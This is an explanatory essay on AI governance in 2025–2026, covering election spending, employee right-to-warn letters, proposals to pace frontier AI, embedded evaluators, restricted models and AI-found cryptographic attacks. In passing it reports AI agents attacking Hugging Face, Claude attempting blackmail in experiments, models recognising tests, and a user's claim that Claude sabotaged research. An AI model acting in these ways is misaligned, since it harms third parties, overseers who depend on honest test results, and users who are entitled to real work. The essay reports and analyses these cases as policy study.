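Both sides of the regulation dispute built networks of super PACs, which are American political committees that can spend unlimited amounts on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future wanted light national regulation that would override stricter state laws. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) reported that Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First, Leading the Future's main opponent. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) identified the recipient as Public First Action, a non-profit tied to three super PACs. The table mainly uses figures from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

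| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Prominent backers | Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman | Anthropic, its co-founder Dario Amodei |
| Spent on the midterms | At least $54 million | Over $63 million, by its own count |
| Candidates for Congress it backed | 48 | 17 |
| Elected | 41 | 10 |

The totals depend on what people count. Citation Needed, which tracks political spending by technology companies, recorded only $37.3 million for Leading the Future's network, in 239 separate expenditures. One of the network's groups doesn't have to disclose its donors, so outsiders can't fully trace the money. By any of these measures, though, people who wanted stricter rules were no longer the underfunded side.

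They still lost the most expensive contest between the two networks. Bores, who had written New York's AI safety law, ran in the Democratic primary for a seat in Manhattan. Public First spent $15 million to help him and Leading the Future spent $8 million to stop him, and in June he lost to Micah Lasher. Leicht points out in *The Flood* that Lasher had been the favourite from the start, so neither network could convincingly explain what its money had done. The result unexpectedly lost Leading the Future a promised donation. Brockman had already given it $25 million, but he withdrew a promise of $25 million more after OpenAI's employees protested.

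Leicht's broader complaint about the safety side concerned its response to a draft bill of nearly 300 pages, published in mid-2026 by two members of Congress, Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte. The bill would have applied the strongest state rules on frontier AI nationally and strengthened the federal office that tests models, but also overridden many state laws. Leicht thought the safety gains were real and the trade worth discussing. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group connected to Public First, instead ran advertisements against Trahan that hardly mentioned catastrophic risk. The advertisements linked overriding state laws to school shootings, and one ended with pictures of a vigil for dead children.

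Leicht attributes this to the coalition the group had joined. Trade unions, child-safety campaigners and populists had helped to defeat earlier limits on state laws, and few of them would give up state laws in exchange for rules on frontier models. The group also expected a better deal if it waited. Leicht calls both choices reasonable, but he worries that politicians who care about safety but disagree with the coalition on another issue will now avoid the subject.

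More money is coming from employees of AI companies as those companies sell shares to the public, and Leicht wants many separate groups, including conservative and pro-technology ones. Opponents would find them harder to attack as a single movement, and candidates could accept help from people who share their other opinions. Supporters of one large organisation answer that only a united coalition with popular allies can win. Leicht's argument is stronger on persuasion, since no single group can talk convincingly to both parties. But his plan is vulnerable to the unilateralist's curse, since any one of these groups could run a campaign that harms all the others.

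#### What happened in November

Democrats won control of Congress on 3 November 2026. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that opposition to data centres helped shape important races. In the NBC exit poll, two thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) describes candidates in Texas, Ohio and Wisconsin who campaigned against data centres and won. Public First helped elect Wiener to the House, along with Manny Rutinel, who had worked on Colorado's AI law.

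It is hard to say how much of this AI caused. The president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections, and The Straits Times' *US midterms* mentions voters' anger about the cost of living and the war in Iran. People who worry about a data centre's electricity use also don't necessarily worry about losing control of AI, although they may be more willing to listen to those who do.

The money probably decided little. Many of Leading the Future's 41 winners held safe seats. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, looked at the 12 competitive races called by the next morning and found that the side backed by the crypto and AI industries had lost nine. Her figures combine the two industries, and crypto spent much more, including $64 million in a failed attempt to defeat one Senate candidate in Ohio. Public First's results don't show much influence either.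 Its candidates won 10 of 17 races, a lower rate than its rival's, and several of the Republicans it supported lost, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*.

Winners also did not always do what their backers wanted. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the new governor of Florida, who then supported the kind of state regulation its donors opposed. But a group needs far fewer supporters to block a law than to pass one. Most bills need 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate, as Leading the Future's spokesman pointed out after the election, and the president can veto any that pass. Safety advocates will therefore need Republican votes for any federal law, just after an election in which attacking the AI industry mostly helped Democrats.

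## Laboratory staff and executives who ask for government limits, 2024 to 2026

Safety researchers at an AI company owe their employer confidentiality, but many also feel a duty to prevent harm because they believe its products could one day kill a great many people. These duties rarely conflict while managers listen to their concerns. If managers stop listening, researchers can keep arguing in private, speak publicly or resign. Those who criticize the company publicly may lose access to the models and meetings that made their criticism worth hearing, and those who own shares also have money at stake.

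Employees can have safety reasons for keeping secrets too. An account of how a company nearly lost control of a model may also reveal how the company made the model so capable. Alignment researchers face the same problem when they publish papers.

### OpenAI's exit terms and the right to warn

In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company or tell anyone about the promise, and that those who refused to sign could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, refused, and said the shares made up about 85% of his family's net worth. Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares and that the clause allowing this embarrassed him. The company soon released most former staff from the promise not to criticise it.

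Such a clause does harm even if nobody enforces it, because outsiders could take former employees' silence as a sign that they had nothing serious to report, when some may have been protecting their savings.

In June 2024 a group of current and former employees published an open letter asking for a "right to warn" about AI. The Hill reported that the 13 signatories came from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and that six withheld their names. The South China Morning Post noted in *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections* that OpenAI had recently dissolved one of its best-known safety teams. The signatories argued that without effective government oversight of AI companies, employees were "among the few people who can hold them accountable to the public". Their confidentiality agreements let them complain only to the companies that might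 be at fault. Ordinary whistleblower law offered little help because it mostly protects people who report crimes, and many of the risks they feared involved nothing illegal.

They wanted AI companies to make four commitments:

- not to forbid criticism about risks, or punish critics by withholding money they have earned;
- to give staff an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body;
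- to support a culture of open criticism, in which staff can speak publicly as long as they protect trade secrets;
- not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

The last commitment is the hardest for a company to accept, partly because the unilateralist's curse applies when thousands of people could each publish a secret. Requiring staff to try other channels first is a reasonable protection because better-informed colleagues may correct a mistake, though the employee still has to judge when those channels have failed.

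No company seems to have adopted all four commitments as written. OpenAI published a policy on raising concerns in October 2024. Anthropic admitted that it had put non-disparagement clauses in some severance agreements and said it would stop. It later promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy not to use such clauses to discourage staff from raising safety concerns publicly.

SB 53, the California law that Newsom signed in 2025, gave some of these demands legal force from January 2026. Developers of frontier models may not punish employees for telling the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain colleagues about a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, or use contracts to prevent such reports. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. These protections cover only staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents, and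 they don't cover going to the press. Other employees have to rely on general whistleblower law. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a federal bill in May 2025 to protect AI staff more widely.

### What laboratory staff asked for in July 2026

*Pacing the Frontier*, published on 28 July 2026, attracted far more signatures, and the biggest employers supported it. The signatories say that leading companies think they could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then outrun people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They say society may need the option to "buy time", but each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone.

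The signed statement *Pacing the Frontier* makes one request, that the US government support international work on technical and political tools for controlling how fast automated AI research advances. It doesn't specify what the tools are, when anyone should use them or how slow progress should be. The request resembles MIRI's 2024 proposal for an "off switch".

Some news reports described the staff's request as a demand for an immediate slowdown. *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), a CNN report carried by ABC7 Los Angeles, said that staff had urged the government to slow the pace of development. Stan's *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (2026) more accurately reported that the signatories hadn't yet asked anyone to pause or slow AI.

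Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote in a personal comment that "we must coordinate to slow down the race". John Schulman, who co-founded OpenAI and later became chief scientist at Thinking Machines, wanted laboratories to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

The letter had 1,134 signatures on its first day. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of that day's list, lists 867 named signatories and 267 anonymous ones. The total reached 1,224 a day later, according to Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, and Willison later recorded 1,324. Most of the prominent names came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. They included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, Google's head of AI safety, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

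OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. Meta declined to comment, and Google hadn't replied when CNN published its report. Altman said he had discussed the need to slow AI development with White House officials and that OpenAI had helped shape the letter's wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

OpenAI's role makes the letter weaker evidence of independent opinion among staff, since an employee takes little risk by signing something the employer likes. Still, nearly a quarter of the first signatories stayed anonymous. The request also placed no burden on the companies until somebody built the tools. The signatories asked for much less than a ban on superintelligence, so the letter doesn't refute the DeepMind researcher who doubted that many laboratory staff would publicly support one. It does show that many staff thought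 governments should prepare to slow AI, and preparation is worth starting early if verification tools take years to develop.

### Amodei's call to slow down, and the evaluators

Amodei had already asked for binding rules in June. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compared governments to Treebeard, the wise but slow tree in *The Lord of the Rings*. He wanted independent experts to test powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. An agency could then block or withdraw dangerous models, in a system similar to the American aviation regulator's inspection of aircraft before they fly, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.

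Amodei went further on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), writing that developers must slow how fast they improve AI's capabilities. He said that AI was increasingly helping to build its successors (recursive self-improvement) and that progress had become drastically faster since about the summer. He was also alarmed by the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. He feared that within six to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

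Amodei thought pausing AI would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers would have had nothing useful to do with the extra time. In his view, studying the alignment of those early models was like trying to learn human psychology from bacteria. He shared Belrose's view that alignment research needs advanced models, but thought current models were now good enough, so an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. But a company can also use this reasoning to keep postponing a slowdown, because the next generation of models will always be more informative.

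Amodei proposed that companies let independent evaluators work inside them, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on progress, and that governments seek an agreement with China. The companies would need government help to reach their agreement because some kinds of coordination between competitors are legally difficult. He also wanted to keep advanced chips out of China so that American companies could slow down without losing their lead.

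Altman agreed the same day and promised to give evaluators similar access. Musk wrote "Dario is right", although *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call* (International Business Times) noted that Anthropic was a major customer for his data centres. *The AI safety debate* (The Indian Express) reports more varied reactions. Microsoft's Satya Nadella supported careful pacing but warned against leaving oversight to a handful of companies. Mark Zuckerberg said developers already had strong reasons to make their systems safe. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, thought regulation was too weak and called for an immediate, indefinite and international moratorium.

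Anthropic began the first step in October, giving six employees of METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, company computers, office space and access to internal tools. Anthropic explained in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it couldn't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help criminals or competitors, so it would let outsiders see the evidence and report their conclusions. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), METR can publish without Anthropic's approval, but Anthropic can remove information in narrow categories agreed in advance. METR may then say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. Evaluators with the lowest level of access still need permission to publish.

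These terms are much better than letting a company approve its own reviews, but six people can check only a small part of what a frontier developer does. Anthropic compared the six to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks. Jacob Krell, a security specialist quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, replied that banks get whole teams with rotating staff and decades of experience. He expected the six to spend most of their time just keeping up with the documents.

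METR had been studying the speed of Anthropic's research under a separate arrangement. It could freely state its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that publishing the causes of the acceleration would give other developers a roadmap for going faster. He may be right, but outside scientists can't check the assessment without that evidence.

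### The essays of 30 November

Anthropic and OpenAI both published essays about limiting AI on 30 November 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed five principles for a federal law: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement, and a way to pace the most capable models. But he considered a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

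He now wanted oversight to begin before a company released a model. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), developers would assess a model's risks before training it and again before using it internally. This earlier oversight fits the July attack, which involved models still in testing. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports that the government could temporarily halt development of a model that had become too powerful to contain easily.

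Under Amodei's speed limit, developers would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successors. An agency could extend the wait, and safety work would be exempt. Amodei also said that Anthropic would voluntarily wait 14 days, and that it had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It was using the time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, and would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied by January. Smaller research projects continued, so the delay would set Anthropic's progress back by somewhat less than six weeks.

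Hours later, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman proposed a different kind of limit, on how far AI could exceed human abilities. They argued that even a perfectly aligned system could escape human control if it became too intelligent for people to understand. Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before crossing each threshold, and the limits could rise as safety methods and people's own abilities improved. The first threshold would depend mainly on whether people could still monitor what a model was doing.

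OpenAI's position changed considerably. In 2023, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever wrote in *Governance of superintelligence* that stopping the development of superintelligence would be risky and might require global surveillance. By November 2026, OpenAI said it would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

OpenAI suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, to help set the thresholds. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admitted that laboratories calculate it differently and that it misses some improvements in reasoning. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that OpenAI didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. OpenAI relied on laboratories to agree with each other, while Amodei wanted Congress to decide.

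Most of these ideas were still only proposals in early December.

| Proposal | In place in early December 2026 | Still missing |
|---|---|---|
| International tools to pace AI | A US–China hotline for AI incidents | Agreed limits and ways to verify them |
| Embedded evaluators | METR's team at Anthropic, OpenAI's promise, and a voluntary White House accord on outside evaluation | A legal requirement |
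| A wait before new models help build others | Anthropic's 14-day experiment | A law requiring 60 to 90 days |
| Government power to halt a model | Amodei's outline | A federal law |
| Limits on superintelligence | OpenAI's decision to publish its perplexity results | Thresholds, inspectors and penalties |
| Stricter chip exports | Three bills in negotiations over a defence law | Approval by Congress |

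#### How much a waiting period would slow progress

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) thought 14 days was absurdly short. After the September essay, he had compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's offer to slowing to 50. He now thought the offer was closer to slowing to 85, and he still wanted development to stop.

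His criticism is easier to assess with a simple calculation. During the wait, researchers can still use the previous model. Suppose the new model would let them work $k$ times as fast. In a wait of $w$ days, the old model helps them do what the new one would help them do in $w/k$ days, so the time they lose is

$$w\left(1-\frac{1}{k}\right).$$

Häggström assumed for the sake of argument that it would take six more generations of Claude, Anthropic's model, to get from the start of runaway self-improvement to extremely capable AI. The table shows the total time lost over six generations.

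| Length of each wait | New model makes research 1.25 times as fast | Twice as fast | Ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 17 days | 42 days | 76 days |
| 60 days | 72 days | 180 days | 324 days |
| 90 days | 108 days | 270 days | 486 days |

The rule is sensibly designed because it slows progress most when each new model is a big improvement. Amodei compares it to the control rods in a nuclear reactor. It also gives people the whole waiting period to study a new model before that model helps build another. But Häggström is right about Anthropic's version, which would gain less than three months even if every model made research ten times as fast. Amodei calls it a "first small step". The version he proposes for legislation could gain more than a year.

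### Commercial interest and regulatory capture

Companies that ask for regulation may be hoping to shape it to their advantage. When an industry gains control of the rules or the officials who enforce them, economists call it regulatory capture. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of this in 2025. The essays of November 2026 came shortly after Anthropic's stock-market debut, which UA.News says raised $81.3 billion.

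In Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objected to Amodei's plan because he thought the biggest laboratories could afford the lawyers, write the rules and keep everyone else out. He also complained that Amodei had written pages about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the officials who could shut it down.

His objection about competitors is only partly convincing, because rules for frontier models burden the companies that already build them and leave most small companies alone. But the rules would affect a newcomer trying to catch up, which may be enough to protect the leaders. Amodei also makes demands in his essay that a company seeking protection would probably avoid. He wants states to be free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and he doesn't want compliance with federal rules to protect a developer from lawsuits.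 In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi agrees with him on both points.

Outsiders should judge Anthropic mainly by the legal text it supports, rather than by its chief executive's essay. In October somebody leaked a draft bill that the company had been promoting in Congress, and one of its lobbyists publicly promised revisions, including to the part on whether federal rules would override state laws. The economist Alex Tabarrok responded to the general accusation of regulatory capture by arguing that capture usually happens slowly and behind closed doors, whereas people were debating AI rules in public and most of them distrusted the industry. The leak partly supports him, since Anthropic promised changes once other people could read the draft.

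Le Pogam's worry about officials is harder to answer. Publishing evaluators' findings would help people check the regulator as well as the companies, but only if they included enough evidence.

### Whether companies can slow down without a law

Anthropic and OpenAI both say they can't rely on voluntary restraint. OpenAI paused most work on its most capable models in September and said this had a "real competitive cost". It also complained that it had to make such decisions without knowing whether its rivals followed similar standards. According to Freedom Bunker, Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reported that METR had found Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, even though the company's chief executive had just called for a slowdown.

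Automating AI research could put a company that pauses further behind its competitors. 80,000 Hours (2026), a charity that gives career advice, explains that a company that pauses for a month today falls about a month behind, but a competitor with AI that can do all its research might make several months' progress in that time. This is a good reason to agree on rules early, and it also explains why a company might abandon its own rules. In 2025 OpenAI gave itself permission to relax some safety requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable protection.

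Amodei mainly replies that competition can also spread good practices. Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which Anthropic safety practices attracted them, and he says those companies often become much more interested in the same practices. OpenAI's quick promise to admit evaluators supports his view, but it isn't strong evidence that rivals will copy a six-week pause, because giving a few evaluators desks is a much smaller commitment than delaying a model. Amodei accepts that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

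A law would have its own problems. OpenAI's thresholds delay a company only until it proves that a model is safe, but 80,000 Hours points out that models can now often recognise when they are being tested, so passing is weaker evidence of safety than it used to be. A model that fails also already exists, so someone could steal it. A limit on computing power would take effect earlier and wouldn't depend on those tests, but developers could partly evade it with more efficient training methods. Amodei's combination of thresholds and waiting periods is probably better than either alone, since the wait doesn't depend on a model's test results.

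### Speaking from inside or leaving

Other employees concluded that they shouldn't work at these companies. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI before Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives in a race towards self-improving superintelligence. His interviews came a few days before Amodei's essay, according to Qubit's *Az Anthropic vezére szerint ideje globálisan lassítani az AI-fejlesztéseket* (2026). Amodei didn't cite the resignation as a reason, so it is unclear whether it influenced him.

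Resigning makes a warning more believable, because the person has given up a salary and often company shares. The employer also loses most of its power to punish them, unless they have signed away the right to speak. But people who resign stop seeing new evidence, so their knowledge soon becomes outdated. The company may also replace them with someone less worried.

Anthropic makes a similar argument for its own existence. In a passage quoted by Lawfare, the company calls its work a "calculated bet" and argues that if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better to have developers who care about safety at the frontier. But every laboratory can believe this about itself. If several do, each speeds up the race while trying to make it safer, and together they may create the situation they all cite to justify taking part.

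William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher who signed the right-to-warn letter, suggests in *Principles for the AGI Race* asking what rules would be good for anyone in a similar position to follow, since people who judge only their own case can easily deceive themselves. His principles are meant to help developers work out whether racing to build a dangerous technology is really the best option or just hubris, and to limit the damage if they are wrong.

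By that standard, a laboratory should at least say in advance what evidence would make it stop. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it couldn't build AI safely. Zvi objects that Amodei doesn't explain how the company would find this out or why anyone should expect it to act. He also wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every relevant country and company took part. Amodei's current answer cites both his fear of authoritarian states and his belief that safe AI is possible, so readers can't tell which matters more to him.

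Employees who stay can influence a company if enough of them act together, as OpenAI's staff did when they protested against Brockman's political donations. Jan Leike instead resigned from OpenAI in 2024, complaining that it had neglected safety in favour of products. He then joined Anthropic, and in 2026 he signed *Pacing the Frontier*. His case suggests that an employee can object to one company's conduct without giving up on all AI companies, but moving to a competitor also gives it another talented researcher for the AI race.

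## Restricted models, pre-reviewed results and late incident reports, 2025 to 2026

By 2026 frontier developers were withholding whole models, particular abilities within released models, and some research results. They mostly decided for themselves what to withhold, although governments had begun to intervene. They also had a new kind of incident to report, in which their own agents had broken into other organisations' computers. Secrecy can keep a dangerous result from attackers, but the victims of an accident cannot protect themselves if they are not told about it.

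### Who may use a restricted model

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but did not offer it to the public, because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave access to more than 40 organisations, including large technology companies, infrastructure providers and security firms, so that they could repair their systems before attackers had anything similar. According to Banyan Hill's *AI Is Starting to Act on Its Own*, an investment newsletter, the model had already found thousands of bugs, including one that had been in OpenBSD, an operating system designed to be hard to attack, for 27 years.

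Glasswing is a form of structured access that gives a small group early access. This suits software flaws well because participants can fix what they find. But Anthropic chose the participants, much as OpenAI chose its research partners for GPT-2, and a volunteer who maintains a small but widely used program may need the help more than a large company does.

OpenAI restricted only some of a model's abilities. On 1 September 2026 it announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach "Critical", the highest level of cyber risk in its safety framework. Two days later it began releasing a version that refuses advanced cyber requests. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber functions. OpenAI plans to admit more users and relax the safeguards through a programme called Daybreak. The company wrote the framework, assessed the model and chose the testers, so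 outsiders who disagree with any of these decisions can do little to change them.

Governments can also restrict a model after its release. In June 2026 Anthropic took down Claude Fable 5 after the US government ordered it to suspend access for all foreign nationals. In Cremieux's *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone*, an anonymous biologist thought Anthropic was partly responsible for the order because it had compared advanced AI to nuclear weapons and asked for regulation. The biologist also complained that Fable 5's biology safeguards blocked questions about personal health and undergraduate coursework. The first complaint is speculative, since the biologist doesn't establish that an essay by Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, influenced the order. The second is about a real problem that mostly affects people who intend no harm.

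Anthropic limited a later model, Fable 5.2, in a less visible way. According to *One AI Company's 'Overcaution' Seems to Be Many Users' 'Sabotage'* (Pearl, 2026), a user named Pietro Schirano accused Claude of trying to "sabotage" machine-learning research at every stage. A spokesman responded that the company had limited some AI research skills during training, including work on kernels, the low-level code that runs calculations on AI chips. He denied that the company degraded the model's answers while people were using it.

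Withholding a skill could slow other people's progress towards self-improving AI, a capability externality that alignment researchers have worried about for years. But users can't easily tell a missing skill from excessive caution or deliberately bad work, and a researcher who gets a poor answer may draw a wrong conclusion from it. Schirano responded by sending the work to competitors' models. A restriction that only one company adopts may therefore move research to its rivals more than it slows it down. Anthropic could reduce the confusion by listing the limited skills and having the model tell users when a request involves one.

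Some restrictions now apply to a company's own employees. ynet's *כולם חשבו שה-AI פיצח את ההצפנה של האינטרנט. ואז הגיעה האמת* reports that Anthropic suspended the full rollout of one advanced model among its staff. Amodei said that no safety or security incident, or well-founded suspicion of one, had prompted the decision. Limiting staff access addresses a danger that Glasswing and Astra's refusals leave open. Choosing trustworthy users makes deliberate misuse less likely, but a model can also cause harm that no user intended. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were experimental systems that OpenAI was still testing, and no customer had asked for the attack.

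### Safety reasons and commercial reasons

Whittlestone and Ovadya warned in 2019 that a company could cite misuse to protect a commercial advantage. Google DeepMind offers a test case. In April 2025 the *Financial Times*, citing current and former researchers, reported that DeepMind had made it harder to publish research. "Strategic" papers on generative AI had to wait six months, and researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper should come out. The company was most reluctant to publish ideas that competitors could use and findings that made its Gemini models look bad. One current employee said the company had stopped a paper showing that Gemini was less capable or less safe than its rivals. A person close to DeepMind replied that it still published hundreds of papers a year.

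The reported rules at DeepMind look mainly commercial. A policy meant to prevent misuse would hold back instructions that help attackers, share them with people who can build a defence, and publish them once the defence is ready. A company protecting its business would instead hold back whatever helps competitors or embarrasses it. Customers and regulators need to know when a company finds that its own model is unsafe, and keeping that finding secret protects only the company.

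The test fails when both motives lead to the same decision. A better training method, for example, is a trade secret and also the kind of result that MIRI wanted to keep from the field. A six-month embargo on it might slow the race a little, whatever the company's reason. Outsiders can learn more from how a company treats results that are unflattering but harmless to publish, because the two motives then conflict.

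Disclosure can also benefit a company commercially. Anthropic had published experiments in which Claude tried to blackmail a supervisor, and in November 2025 it announced that it had disrupted a hacking campaign by what it believed was a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude. Jones (2025) argued in *Spotting cybercrime is working for Anthropic’s marketing* that such reports had strengthened the company's reputation for transparency and drawn attention to its lead in AI. She also cited research suggesting that scandals generally hurt companies and that vague, repeated disclosures can make customers sceptical. Outsiders need enough evidence to check the reports because the company can benefit from them, though that benefit doesn't make them false.

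### The attack on HAWK

Anthropic's disclosure of its first cryptography result of 2026 was fairly uncontroversial. The result concerned HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, which is a method for proving that a message or website is authentic. HAWK's designers had entered it in a competition run by NIST, the US standards institute, to find schemes that would remain secure against quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review. An Anthropic researcher with a background in theoretical computer science, but no expertise in this branch of cryptography, then set several copies of Mythos Preview to work on it. The copies found a much better attack in about 60 hours, for roughly \$100,000.

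HAWK relies on a hard problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Mythos Preview found a symmetry in HAWK's lattice that nobody had exploited before, and the attack effectively halves the strength of a key. For HAWK-256, a small version of the scheme, the expected work fell from $2^{64}$ operations to $2^{38}$, a factor of 67 million. The estimates for the larger versions fell from $2^{150}$ to $2^{108}$ and from $2^{288}$ to $2^{182}$ (The Hacker News, 2026), which are still far too large for a practical attack.

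Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the weakness in June. It published the paper and working code on 28 July and notified NIST's public mailing list at the same time, according to *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). The US government and some companies had received advance copies. Nobody had deployed HAWK, so full publication endangered no users. The designers soon withdrew it from the competition. Doubling the size of its keys would have restored its security but removed much of its appeal.

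Keeping the attack secret would probably not have worked for long. *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026) reports that another team, working independently with OpenAI's GPT-5.6, attacked HAWK by a different mathematical route. If two groups using different models can find weaknesses in the same scheme at about the same time, a group that withholds such a result should assume that others will soon find it too.

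A second result Anthropic released that day shows why review before publication can take so long. Mythos Preview had made the best attack on a weakened version of AES 200 to 800 times faster. AES is the most widely used method for encrypting data with a shared key. The full cipher has ten rounds of scrambling and the attack works on only seven, so it put nobody's data at risk. The model took about a week to find the improvement, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident it was correct. They couldn't test this attack by running it, unlike the attack on the small version of HAWK.

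Anthropic ended its July post by asking what researchers should do if a model found an attack on cryptography already in use. It wanted academics, companies and governments to work out an answer together, and they had about four months to do so.

### The lattice papers of November

When a browser connects to a bank, the two computers use public-key cryptography to agree on a secret key and prove who they are. Most such connections have relied on RSA or elliptic curves, which a large quantum computer could break. In 2024 NIST published two replacements built on lattice problems, ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for signatures. Both use structured lattices, whose extra algebraic regularity makes the schemes more efficient. Cryptographers have long known that this regularity might also help an attacker.

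On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers on lattices and credited the results to an unreleased Claude research model. The main paper presents a quantum algorithm for some of the problems behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA. When the lattice is enlarged in one particular way, the resources the algorithm needs grow quasi-polynomially, which is much slower than the exponential growth that makes encryption secure. The other three papers increased Anthropic's confidence in unstructured lattices. Root.cz reports that Anthropic also published proofs of the main claims in Lean 4, a language in which a computer can check every logical step.

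An algorithm whose number of steps grows more slowly can still be useless at realistic sizes. For example, an old attack on a lattice of size $n$ might take $2^{n/2}$ steps and a new one $2^{(\log_2 n)^3}$. These formulas are invented and much simpler than the real ones.

| Size $n$ | Old attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | $2^{128}$ steps | $2^{512}$ steps |
| 1,024 | $2^{512}$ steps | $2^{1000}$ steps |
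| 4,096 | $2^{2048}$ steps | $2^{1728}$ steps |

The new attack eventually outperforms the old one, but only at sizes where neither is feasible. The relevant size is the degree of the algebraic structure, which the ML-KEM and ML-DSA standards fix at 256. Their stronger versions add more components of the same degree, so the new attack's advantage doesn't appear.

The main outside assessment came from the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of 21 cryptographers from universities including MIT, Stanford, Cornell and Johns Hopkins. Its purpose is to review advances in code-breaking and advise on disclosing them, warning affected people and preparing systems. Novaknown's *Anthropic Didn't Crack Encryption. The NSA's 'Immediately' Rests on a Secret* (2026) quotes the group as calling the attack's scale "galactic". Even $2^{1000}$ quantum operations, a number with 302 digits, would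 be far too few to break the weakest versions of the standards.

CIRG still took the result seriously. It expected other researchers to improve the attack, and saw the main question as whether improvements could ever bring the cost of breaking the real standards within reach. It advised organisations to:

- continue replacing RSA and elliptic curves, which a quantum computer could break with far fewer resources;
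- use the highest security level that each system can support;
- combine schemes that rely on different mathematics, so that one discovery can't break both.

It also asked NIST to prioritise standardising more varied schemes, even if they are less efficient, The Free Press Journal reports. Anthropic agreed that the findings lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices, though it still considered ML-KEM and ML-DSA among the strongest public-key schemes available. Chris Peikert, a lattice expert at the University of Michigan, called the situation "uncomfortable, largely new territory for cryptography" (Pearl, 2026, *Anthropic Cryptography Bombshell Revealed to Be ‘Nothingburger’ in a Good Way*).

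CIRG's assessment is credible because its members know the subject and, by Anthropic's account, are independent of the company. It can't fully replace open review, because Anthropic had given several members the drafts in advance and the group published only an initial opinion. But anyone can now examine the papers, and the Lean proofs make a simple logical error in the main claims unlikely. It is harder to estimate how far the attack might improve, because the machines needed to run it don't exist.

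### Rumours before publication

According to Coin Insider's *Anthropic's AI-Discovered Quantum Attack Poses No Immediate Threat to Current Encryption*, Anthropic had sent drafts to several cryptographers on 16 November and had also shared them with the US government. The next day MIT hosted a workshop on lattices. Enough people now knew something about the papers for rumours to start, but nobody had told the public which kind of cryptography the papers concerned.

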